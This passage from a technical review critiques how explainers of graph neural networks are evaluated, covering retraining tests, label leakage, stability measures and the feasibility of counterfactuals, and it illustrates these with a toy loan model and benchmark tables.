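The results for real explainers are less clear. On every dataset but one, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones. *GInX-Eval* suggests that informative edges are strongly correlated, so that losing a few of them at random causes much of the drop in accuracy. It also reports that several explainers did no better than Random, including PGExplainer and RCExplainer, the latter recommended by Kosan and colleagues. But it later describes both as performing well on the same score, so the result is hard to interpret.

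### Keeping and dropping columns in the loan data

The loan model is small enough to run the test by hand, using whole columns of data instead of edges. It denies anyone who has both low income (A) and high debt (B), or who has a recent default (C), and it ignores whether they rent (D). We label each of the sixteen equally likely combinations of these features with the bank's decision, then train a new model on only some of the columns. The original model agrees with every label, so each ratio equals the new model's accuracy.

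| Columns the new model receives | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1 |
| C | 0.875 |
| A, B and D | 0.625 |
| A and B | 0.625 |
| C and D | 0.875 |
| None | 0.625 |

With C alone, the new model denies everyone with a default and accepts everyone else. It is wrong only about applicants with low income and high debt but no default, who make up an eighth of the total, so {C} has a Reproducibility+ of 0.875. Its Reproducibility− is 0.625, because a model trained without C is right about every applicant with both low income and high debt, a quarter of the total, but about only half of the rest.

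A Reproducibility− of 0.625 looks as though most of the model's accuracy survived the loss of C. But a model that receives no columns and denies everybody is also right 62.5% of the time. Removing C has therefore destroyed everything that was useful beyond the overall denial rate. The ratios need to appear next to this majority-class baseline, or be rescaled:

(new accuracy − baseline) / (original accuracy − baseline)

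On this scale, C alone scores 0.67 and the other three columns score 0.

The baseline matters for the benchmark too. IMDB-B has two classes, so the larger class contains at least half of the graphs. Kosan and colleagues' GNN has an accuracy of 0.83 on this dataset, so a new model that ignores its input and always predicts the larger class would get a ratio of at least 0.5/0.83, or about 0.60.

The row for A and B shows another problem. Together, low income and high debt guarantee a denial, so {A, B} is a correct factual explanation for any applicant who has both. Yet a model retrained on those two columns does no better than the baseline, because the test also counts the three quarters of applicants who don't have both, and the explanation is of little use for classifying them.

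### What the benchmark measured

Kosan and colleagues ran both tests on six datasets, with explanations of one to ten edges. Reproducibility+ usually rose as explanations grew but seldom reached 1. Reproducibility− stayed close to 1 even after they removed the ten highest-ranked edges.

Ten edges are only a tenth of an average IMDB-B graph, so a high Reproducibility− isn't surprising there. It is more surprising for AIDS, whose molecules have about 16 bonds. A new GNN trained on what remains must be using something that survives the loss of more than half the bonds. One candidate is molecule size, because the larger molecules are still larger after an explainer removes ten bonds from each.

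SubgraphX has its own results, because Kosan and colleagues had explanations from it only for test graphs. The table gives its ratios with their standard deviations:

| Dataset | Reproducibility+, 1 edge | Reproducibility+, 10 edges | Reproducibility−, 1 edge | Reproducibility−, 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 1.11 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.06 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| Mutag | 0.86 ± 0.43 | 1.08 ± 0.00 | 1.08 ± 0.00 | 1.08 ± 0.00 |
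| IMDB-B | 1.07 ± 0.16 | 1.05 ± 0.09 | 0.82 ± 0.28 | 0.86 ± 0.28 |
| AIDS | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| NCI1 | 1.05 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |

A ratio above 1 means that the new GNN was more accurate than the original. Taken literally, the first cell means that one bond per molecule predicts mutagenicity better than the whole molecule does. Kosan and colleagues warn that the SubgraphX results are unreliable because they come from few graphs and vary a lot.

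The warning is clearly right for Mutag. The original GNN's accuracy there is 0.925, so the highest possible ratio is 1.08, which means the new GNN made no mistakes. With five-edge explanations, Reproducibility+ is 0.11 ± 0.32, exactly the mean and spread of ten runs in which each new GNN classifies a single test molecule and only one of the ten GNNs gets it right. All of SubgraphX's other Mutag results fit the same pattern.

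Variation between runs is less likely to account for the ratio of 1.11 on Mutagenicity, which has a standard deviation of only 0.02. But the comparison may still be uneven, because the new GNN had only the explanations of about 435 test molecules for training and testing, whereas the original GNN's accuracy comes from a split of all 4,337 molecules.

### When the data contain a second copy

It doesn't follow from the high Reproducibility− scores that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the GNN's predictions, as Kosan and colleagues conclude it does.

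A second hypothetical bank denies everyone with a recent default and considers nothing else. It buys its records from two credit agencies, so the default appears in two identical columns, C and C′, but the model uses only C. The correct explanation of every denial is therefore {C}. If a researcher removes column C and trains a new model, it will learn the same rule from C′ and make no mistakes. The correct explanation then gets a Reproducibility− of 1, the score meant to show that an explainer has missed the cause.

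The explanation {C′} is wrong because the model never reads that column. But its Reproducibility+ and Reproducibility− are both 1, the same as for {C}, so the two ratios don't distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong one. A necessity test on the original model does, because blanking out C′ changes none of the model's decisions, while blanking out C changes the decision for everyone with a default.

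Hooker and colleagues recognised this limitation. If accuracy falls after retraining, they consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the inputs didn't matter or other inputs carry the same information. They therefore keep removing larger shares of the inputs, assuming that accuracy will drop suddenly once every copy of the information is gone. That wouldn't help much with the second bank, because the model ignores C′ and a correct ranking needn't put it next to C.

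They also advise that if a model explicitly selects its features, researchers should hide the ignored ones before retraining. This would solve the second bank's problem, since C′ would be hidden from the new model as well. For most neural networks, though, nobody has a list of ignored inputs.

Exact copies are rare, but partial copies seem to be common. In *GInX-Eval*, a GNN fine-tuned on mutagenicity data was still 85% accurate after half of the edges were removed at random. The ImageNet result, with 90% of the pixels removed, suggests the same.

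Kosan and colleagues give a more careful interpretation in their conclusion, under the heading "Model Explanation vs. Data Explanation", where they say that explainers capture specific signals that the GNN has learned, but not all the signals in the data. Their results support this much better. A factual explanation isn't at fault for omitting evidence that the model didn't use, because it is only supposed to account for the model's prediction. Kosan and colleagues suggest that training the GNN and the explainer together might give more complete explanations. But if the second bank did so and its model still relied on C alone, Reproducibility− would still be 1.

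None of this shows that the explainers in the benchmark were right, because removing ten random edges might also leave Reproducibility− close to 1. The ratio must be compared with a random baseline before it can be evidence for or against an explainer.

*GANMEX* (2020) similarly considers ROAR more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, because ROAR measures a series of retrained models. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two coin flips, where the correct class is the result of the first. An explainer that names whichever coin the model treats as important gets a bad ROAR score if it names the second, because removing that coin leaves the class perfectly predictable. Altering the explainer's output to always name the first coin improves the score, because removing that coin makes the class unpredictable, even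 though the output no longer depends on the model.

Something similar happens with photographs. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels at random from pictures of birds, neither of which uses any information about the model. One erases scattered pixels and the other erases a single rectangle. The table shows the accuracy after retraining:

| Share erased | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
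|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle is by far the better explainer by ROAR's standard, probably because neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Blurring an explainer's output makes its selections more like rectangles and tends to improve the score. Across 81 comparisons on three datasets, one kind of blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 and another in 74, even though blurring can't add information about the model. An explainer can therefore move up a ROAR ranking just by producing smoother maps.

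### Selections that give away the class

The loan table example removes the same columns for every applicant. A real explainer selects features separately for each input, and which features it selects can reveal the class.

Suppose an explainer shows only the housing column for every applicant the bank denied, and only the income column for everyone it accepted. A new model trained on these explanations can predict every decision correctly from which column is filled in, without using the values. Reproducibility+ is therefore 1, although housing has no effect on the original model. Reproducibility− is also 1, because a model trained on the remaining columns can predict every decision from which column is missing.

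*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this problem formally. A selector has no label leakage if, given the selected values, also knowing that the selector selected them doesn't change the class probabilities. The explainer above fails this test because the bank denies 62.5% of all applicants who rent, but 100% of those whose explanation shows that they rent.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a selection alone can severely distort retraining scores, and finds significant leakage for popular explainers on real data. It introduces ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make their outline harder to see. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to its standard deletion tests to address this problem.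 But ROAD doesn't remove the preference for smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring lowered accuracy in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons.

With graphs, the result depends heavily on how the researcher removes an edge. *GInX-Eval* compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero. Deletion reduced the fine-tuned GNN's accuracy by tenths, but zero weights reduced it only by hundredths. The paper concludes that a GNN can still learn from zero-weight edges, so it prefers deletion. Deletion can also leave traces, such as a molecule broken into an unusual number of pieces.

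Leakage may also explain ratios above 1. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if an explainer uses the correct class when it chooses features, a fixed share of the features can predict the class better than all of them. The explainer gives low scores to features that count against the correct class, which makes that class look more certain than it should. An explainer that uses the model's predicted class may leak the prediction instead. That alone wouldn't explain SubgraphX's ratio of 1.11 on Mutagenicity, because a new GNN that only copied the original's predictions would have a ratio of exactly 1.

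### Retraining for shifted data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, published a different retraining test in February 2026. They assume that the parts of a graph that really cause its class will keep predicting it when other things change. A GNN that concentrates on those parts should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs, such as molecules much heavier than those in its training data. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is

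EGS = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%

where both accuracies come from test graphs that differ systematically from the training graphs. The guided GNN learns with an extra penalty:

prediction error + λ · Σ (a_v · g_v)²

For each node v, g_v is the sensitivity of the GNN's output to small changes in that node, and a_v is 1 if the node lies outside the explanation and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages the GNN from relying on nodes outside the explanation, but keeps them in the graph. At test time the GNN receives whole graphs, so it can't predict a graph's class from the shape of a selection.

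Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the others. Guidance from the known correct explanations improved one kind of GNN, a GAT, in all 32 comparisons in their main table. The gains ranged from 2.7% to 10.4% on mutagenicity data divided by weight. Explanations from real explainers usually helped on that data too, but less, and one explainer made the GAT worse on two of the four parts. Another kind of GNN, a GIN, got worse on two parts of a different molecular dataset even with the correct explanations.

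These gains are probably overstated, because each reported score is the highest of three, one for each of the remaining parts of the dataset. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce 32 positive scores in a row.

The score also depends on an extraction step. Zhang and colleagues find the connected pattern that occurs most often in an explainer's individual explanations, then mark every match of that pattern as important. On graphs where the correct pattern was a triangle, the extracted pattern was often three nodes in a row, which occurs almost everywhere. This left no nodes to penalise, so guided training became ordinary training and many explainers scored 0. Those zeros come from the extraction step and show little about the explainers.

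EGS is meant to measure whether an explanation identifies the true causes of a class in the data, so it can penalise a correct explanation of a bad model. For example, a correct explanation of the predictions of the image-recognition system that relied on a copyright tag in pictures of horses would point to the tag. A new model trained to concentrate on the tag would do worse on pictures without one, so the explanation would get a low score even though it described the original model accurately.

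## Stability under noise, new seeds and new architectures

An explainer may select different sets of bonds for the same molecule on different runs. Both sets might be correct, but a chemist who sees only one will probably give it too much weight. Stability tests measure this variation by producing two explanations under slightly different conditions and calculating how similar they are. The tests don't compare either explanation with the model, so a stability score can't show that either is correct.

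Kosan and colleagues vary the input, the explainer's random seed and the architecture of the GNN:

| What changes | What the test checks | When the explanation should change |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | When the change affects what the model relies on |
| The explainer's random seed | Whether the explainer's own randomness affects the result | Never, if the prediction has only one correct explanation |
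| The GNN's architecture | Whether the explanation carries over to another model for the same task | When the two models rely on different parts of the input |

The seed test is the easiest to interpret because the input and the GNN stay the same. User settings can also change an explanation. *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) shows an image where the region highlighted by one method grows with its patch size, and another method's map gets smoother with more samples.

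### How much overlap to expect by chance

Kosan and colleagues score two explanations by the Jaccard similarity of their edges:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

J is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have no edge in common. If two explanations have ten edges each and share s of them, J is s/(20 − s). Sharing five edges gives 0.33, and sharing eight gives 0.67.

Even a worthless explainer gets some overlap. If it picks ten of a graph's n edges at random, twice, the two selections share 100/n edges on average, and J is about

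(100/n) / (20 − 100/n) = 5/(n − 5)

This comes to 0.2 for a graph with 30 edges and about 0.05 for one with 96. If a graph has ten edges or fewer, every explainer selects all of them and J is always 1. A dataset with many small graphs can therefore make any explainer look stable.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, use a measure that corrects for chance:

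φ = 1 − (average variance) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

where d is the number of features and k is the number selected in each run. To get the variance for a feature, they write 1 for each run that selected it and 0 for each run that didn't. Random selections score about 0 whatever the size of the input. For example, two selections of ten edges that share five always have a J of 0.33, but φ is 0 if the graph has 20 edges, 0.25 if it has 30 and 0.44 if it has 100.

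Velmurugan and colleagues generated ten explanations for each case in records from a factory, a hospital and a lender. They compared LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. SHAP's explanations were significantly more stable.

### Measures for scores

Jaccard similarity needs sets, but many explainers return a score for every feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how fast the scores can change as the input changes:

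L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

where E(x) is the list of scores for input x. This is a local Lipschitz estimate. A high value means that some nearby input gets a very different explanation. When the features are categories, so that tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over real examples near x instead.

In one example, an image classifier gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for an altered copy that looked almost the same, but the two explanations were very different. Small changes to images of handwritten digits affected all the explainers tested, and LIME most of all.

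They point out that no single value of L is ideal, so they only compare explainers with one another. Even this comparison requires scores on a common scale, because multiplying all of an explainer's scores by ten also multiplies L by ten.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, keep the input fixed and ask how far the ranking of features can be trusted. They run the explainer many times, so that each feature has a distribution of scores, and rank the features by their average score. The distance between the distributions p and q of two features is

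d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, that means the average scores must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations.

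LIME, SHAP, a random explainer and the counterfactual generator DiCE were each run 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. When the model was a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. On two datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its scores hardly changed between runs. DiCE did badly on a mobile phone dataset, where the random explainer matched or beat it for 82% of inputs. The distances usually changed little with fewer runs, although five runs were too few on the phone data.

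The definition can count an explanation as stable even when chance decides which of two tied features it includes. In the loan example, low income (A) and high debt (B) have the same Shapley value, below that of the default (C) and above that of renting (D). If an explainer estimates these values with a small random error, the estimates for C are clearly separate from those for A and B, but the estimates for A and B overlap almost completely. The top two features are then C and either A or B, depending on chance. The explanation is still 2-stable, because the definition only compares features within the top two.

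Conti and colleagues also describe a group version of the test, which compares every selected feature with every feature left out. For the loan, groups of one and three features pass, but a group of two fails. They found a similar pattern with LIME on a dataset about customers who cancel a service, where the top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of inputs, but the top four for only about 30%.

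### Three runs on the same GNN

Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer with three seeds, kept the top ten edges and compared the runs in pairs. The table shows the range of the three Jaccard similarities, next to the chance level for a graph of average size:

| Dataset | Chance | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
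| Proteins | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Mutag | 0.33 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70–0.75 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| NCI1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.94 |

RCExplainer is the most stable overall, although CF² is slightly more stable on Mutagenicity. GNNExplainer is the least stable on most datasets. Its score of 0.18 on IMDB-B means that two runs share only about three of their ten edges.

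GNNExplainer scores 0.80 on AIDS and 0.47 on Mutagenicity, but the chance level is also much higher on AIDS. The true chance level there may differ from 0.45, because it depends on how many molecules have ten bonds or fewer.

Fixing the size at ten edges can also make a good explainer look unstable. Suppose a GNN relies on two bonds of a 31-bond molecule, and an explainer always finds both. It still has to return ten bonds, so it picks the other eight at random. Two runs then share about 4.2 bonds on average, and J is about 0.27, not far above the chance level of 0.19. Low overlap at a fixed size may therefore come from the randomly chosen edges. A better test would let the explainer stop when its explanation is sufficient, or compare only the highest-ranked edges.

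### Noise and attacks

To test stability under input noise, Kosan and colleagues added random edges between unconnected nodes and compared the explanations before and after. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently among the most stable, while GNNExplainer and CF² were less stable. GNNExplainer and CF² are transductive, so they must be fitted again for each noisy graph. Some of the change in GNNExplainer's explanations may have little to do with noise, since its explanations of IMDB-B graphs already differ greatly between seeds.

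Scores were also worse on IMDB-B. Kosan and colleagues point out that a denser graph gives the explainer more edges to choose from. Having more edges also lowers the chance level, so part of the difference would appear even with random selections.

Kosan and colleagues obtained similar results when they changed the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes. GNNExplainer was again the least stable on the two datasets they show. An adversarial attack that flipped edges did more damage than randomly adding edges. They expected this, because the attack could remove existing edges as well as add new ones.

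A changed explanation can still be sufficient. On Proteins and IMDB-B, some explainers' ten-edge explanations remained about equally sufficient as noise increased. On Mutagenicity and AIDS, sufficiency fell in most cases.

When the noise changes the GNN's prediction, for example from "mutagenic" to "not mutagenic", the explanation ought to change too, but the Jaccard formula in these tests counts that change as instability. Proszewska and Siddharth's framework avoids this by counting only altered graphs for which the model still predicts the original class.

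### Another architecture

Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of their usual GNN, a GCN, with explanations of a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE network. They report that similarity was consistently low, and describe stability across architectures as the hardest kind to achieve. The seed results are a useful control here. The table gives average Jaccard similarities:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
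|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mutag | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

GNNExplainer's explanations of two different GNNs overlap about as much as two of its explanations of the same GNN. Its low scores across architectures are therefore mostly due to seed variation. RCExplainer's explanations do change with the architecture, especially on Proteins, where the similarity falls from 0.88 to 0.40.

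RCExplainer's low score may reflect differences between the four GNNs, which could rely on different bonds even though all are between 87% and 89% accurate on Mutagenicity. In that case, correct explanations would differ too. An explainer that ignored the GNN and always marked the nitro groups would score 1 on this test. To tell whether a low score is a fault, a researcher would need to know what each GNN relies on, which is unknown for these datasets.

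### Counterfactual scores are not comparable

The benchmark's stability scores measure different things for factual and counterfactual explainers. For factual explanations, Kosan and colleagues compare the selected edges. For counterfactuals, they compare the whole altered graphs, including the unchanged parts, which make up most of each graph. The counterfactual scores are much higher. Across seeds on Mutagenicity, RCExplainer scores 0.96 to 0.98 in its counterfactual mode, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 in its factual mode.

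If two runs each delete a different bond from a 30-bond molecule, the two counterfactuals share 28 of the 30 bonds, so J is 0.93 even though the runs have no deletion in common. For a graph with 97 edges, deleting a different edge in each run gives a J of 0.98.

RCExplainer changes about one of the roughly 31 bonds in each Mutagenicity molecule. If every molecule had exactly 31, J would be 1 when two runs deleted the same bond and 0.935 when they deleted different ones. An average J of 0.96 would then mean that the runs deleted the same bond in only about four molecules in ten.

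The architecture scores look even weaker by the same rough calculation. When the GNN changed, RCExplainer chose the same bond for between 7% and 22% of Mutagenicity molecules, although it scored 0.94 to 0.95 on this test and Kosan and colleagues conclude that it is "agnostic" to the architecture.

Kosan and colleagues recognise part of this when they say that RCExplainer's and CF²'s counterfactuals resemble one another because both explainers make so few changes. CLEAR makes far more, and its scores across seeds are only about 0.19 on AIDS and 0.28 on IMDB-B. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many edges each method changes.

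Input noise distorts the score in the other direction. If a researcher adds five edges to a 30-edge graph and the explainer deletes the same edge as before, the two counterfactuals share 29 of 34 edges. J falls to 0.85 although the explanation hasn't changed. The scores also exclude every graph for which either run found no counterfactual. For RCExplainer, that is most of the AIDS and Proteins graphs.

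Comparing only the changed edges would solve most of this. Two runs would then score 1 if they deleted the same edge and 0 if they deleted different edges.

### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

Stability is not enough to judge an explanation by, because a perfectly stable explanation can be false. Suppose a bank tells every applicant it turns down, "You have a recent default." This explanation never changes with the input or the seed, so its Jaccard similarity is always 1 and its L is 0. But it is false for every applicant the bank denied only because of low income and high debt.

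*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection to the Lipschitz measure. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that it also applies to their own measure, because an explainer that always returns the same arbitrary scores gets the highest possible k as long as those scores differ from one another.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) discusses a real network with a local Lipschitz value of zero for every input. The network compares an input with learned examples and weights the results by fixed coefficients. The value is zero because it measures change only in those coefficients. The paper also shows that small changes to an input can alter the explanations of self-explaining models without altering their predictions.

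One reply is to require stability only when it doesn't make the explanation less faithful. *On the Infidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* acknowledges that a constant explanation minimises sensitivity, and proposes averaging explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input. It finds that moderate averaging makes explanations less sensitive and more faithful.

The word "restrained" is important. SmoothGrad is an explainer that averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its L is at most

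G / (2σ)

where G is the size of the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise. Doubling σ halves the limit. With enough noise, the limit approaches zero and nearby inputs get almost the same explanation, whatever the model does there. The formula also shows that stability depends on the model, because a steeper model has a larger G.

*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. The two kinds had similar accuracy on small photographs, but explanations generalised significantly better on the 1-Lipschitz networks for almost all the explainers tested.

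### When the explanation ought to change

Sometimes a small change in the input should produce a different explanation. Suppose the bank defines low income as less than $30,000. Two applicants both have high debt and a recent default, and both rent their homes. One earns $29,999 and the other earns $30,001. The model denies both. These are their exact Shapley values:

| Feature | Income $29,999 | Income $30,001 |
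|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/12 | −1/12 |
| Debt | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Default | 5/24 | 5/12 |
| Renting | 0 | 0 |

Income counts towards denial for one applicant and against it for the other. Both columns are correct, but L is high because the incomes are so close. If the incomes were $29,999.99 and $30,000.01, the scores would differ by the same amount, but the ratio of that difference to the difference in income would be 100 times higher. Counting only inputs that keep the original prediction doesn't help, because the bank denies both applicants.

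Laugel and colleagues raise this problem too. Two neighbouring inputs can have different explanations because they are near different parts of the decision boundary, and L doesn't show whether the explainer or the model caused the difference. They conclude that stability still lacks a proper definition. It is especially unclear how much stability to expect of counterfactuals, which are meant to be as local as possible.

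Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see everything that affected the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model deals with needs the features it relies on consistently. For that person, they suggest, the explanation may even need to be more stable than the model. This is reasonable, but it means that a highly stable explanation may leave out something that affected the prediction.

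### Several correct explanations

An explainer can return different explanations under different seeds because the prediction has more than one. The first loan applicant's denial has two sufficient explanations, {C} and {A, B}, with a Jaccard similarity of 0. An explainer that returns each of them half the time is always correct, but the average similarity between two runs is 0.5. If a case had 59 explanations, about the average in the German credit data, and the explainer was equally likely to return any of them, two runs would return the same one less than 2% of the time.

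GNNExplainer's explanations change between seeds, but their sufficiency varies little. Kosan and colleagues infer from this that several explanations of similar quality exist and that any one alone is incomplete.

That may be right, but the average sufficiency for a dataset is weak evidence for it. Two runs could each return sufficient explanations for 80% of the graphs and fail on different ones. The unnecessary edges in a ten-edge explanation could also change without affecting sufficiency. A more convincing test would take the graphs on which two runs disagree, trim both explanations to the edges they need, and check each for sufficiency separately. If both are sufficient and still differ, the prediction has several explanations. If one is insufficient, the explainer has made a mistake.

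When a prediction has several explanations, it is natural to report them all rather than average over runs. If half the runs return {C} and half return {A, B}, each feature appears in half the runs. A rule that keeps the two most frequent features might then return {A, C}, which no run selected. Listing {C} and {A, B} with their frequencies is more informative, but the frequencies only measure how often the explainer's search finds each explanation, not how much each one matters to the model.

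Long lists are hard to read, so a report might give a few short explanations and state how many others the runs found. Even many runs can miss an explanation that the explainer rarely or never finds.

### Training the model and the explainer together

Kosan and colleagues suspect that instability comes from adding the explainer after the GNN is trained. A post-hoc explainer has no information about how the GNN behaves when its input or initial seed changes. They suggest training the explainer and the GNN together, as they do for the retraining tests.

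Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, describe a way to do this for stability. In its simplest form, their network predicts with

f(x) = θ₁(x)·x₁ + … + θₙ(x)·xₙ

This looks like a linear model, except that a neural network calculates the coefficients θ afresh for each input. The coefficients are the explanation. Without a further constraint, they could change wildly between similar inputs, so training minimises

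prediction error + λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the sensitivity of the output to each feature. If the coefficients stayed fixed as x changed, this sensitivity would equal θ(x) exactly and the penalty would be zero. Any difference comes from changes in the coefficients, so the penalty pushes the network to behave like an ordinary linear model near each input. A larger λ makes explanations more stable but can reduce accuracy.

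This method produces a new model, so it can't explain an existing one. Building interpretability into a GNN also doesn't guarantee stability. Proszewska and Siddharth measured the overlap between repeated explanations of graph kernel networks and a network that uses learned examples, and found low consistency for all of them, especially on real data. But these networks still needed a separate explainer for single predictions, so the results don't directly test a GNN and an explainer trained together.

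Joint training also can't remove a second reason that the model uses. If a jointly trained bank model still denies loans for (A and B) or C, the first applicant has two sufficient explanations. Training could make the explainer choose {C} every time, which would raise its stability score to 1, but the applicant would never learn that her income and debt were also enough for a denial.

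## Feasibility and whether it applies to factual explanations

In the toy loan model, the applicant with low income, high debt and a recent default would get the loan if her income weren't low and she had no recent default. That counterfactual is correct, but she can't act on it right away, because she can't undo the default and can only wait until it is no longer recent.

A counterfactual is feasible if it could exist, or if someone could reach it, under the rules of its domain. For example, a loan applicant can't get younger, and each kind of atom in a molecule can form only certain numbers of bonds. Kosan and colleagues checked whether counterfactual molecules obeyed one such chemical rule. They didn't run the check on factual explanations, because they consider feasibility irrelevant for those explanations.

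### Feasibility and its neighbours

Several other properties overlap with feasibility. In this table, x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual, f is the model and y* is the outcome the person wants.

| Property | What it requires | Usual formula | Loan advice that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the wanted outcome | f(x′) = y* | "Wait until your default is old", when income and debt would still lead to a denial |
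| Proximity | The change is small | Low distance d(x, x′) | "Earn $50,000 more", when $5,000 would be enough |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Low share of changed features | "Change your income, debt and address", when income would be enough |
| Plausibility | The result resembles real cases | High log p(x′), where p is the estimated density of the data | "Earn $300,000 a year by working one hour a week" |
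| Actionability | This person can make the change | Features she can't change keep their values | "Earn $10,000 more", to someone with no way of doing so |
| Causal consistency | The changes fit with how features affect one another | None is standard | "Get a master's degree without getting any older" |

The master's degree example comes from *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020), which uses "feasible" to mean causally consistent. Ferrario and Loi point out that a change can be feasible in this sense without being actionable, because a rise of $10,000 may be easy for an affluent applicant and out of reach for a poor one.

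Other researchers use "feasibility" differently. In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, Kinjo (2026) measures plausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to its nearest training examples, and describes this as feasibility with respect to the data. Elsewhere in the paper, "feasibility" means staying close to the original input.

Amgoud and Cooper's Feasibility axiom requires an explanation to be part of the actual input. Every factual explanation meets it, but a counterfactual such as "if your income had been $35,000" does not. Their Novelty axiom requires that an explanation share nothing with the input. They prove that no explainer can satisfy both axioms if it must always return an explanation and never an empty one, because a non-empty set can't be part of the input and also share nothing with it.

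The properties in the table can also conflict. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) shows two counterfactuals for a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One is a real recording from the dataset, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other is an altered copy at a distance of 3.88, but it contains a spike that makes it unlike the real data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either one plausible. They also give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense.

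### Why recourse needs constraints

Recourse is a set of changes that a person could make to get a different decision. The original counterfactual method, by Wachter and colleagues, minimises

L(f(x′), y*) + d(x, x′)

where L is a penalty for missing the wanted outcome. Ferrario and Loi note that this formula has no feasibility constraint. If the bank's model is very sensitive to age, a slightly lower age may be the cheapest way to change the outcome, and the method will then recommend it.

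Later methods add constraints. In one approach that Ferrario and Loi describe, an explainer generates several counterfactuals and then applies rules based on experts' causal knowledge. For example, a rule could reject any counterfactual in which an applicant gains a master's degree but is less than two years older. Another approach prefers counterfactuals in dense regions of the dataset. Ferrario and Loi cite FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, for the first approach, while Keane and colleagues relate it to the second.

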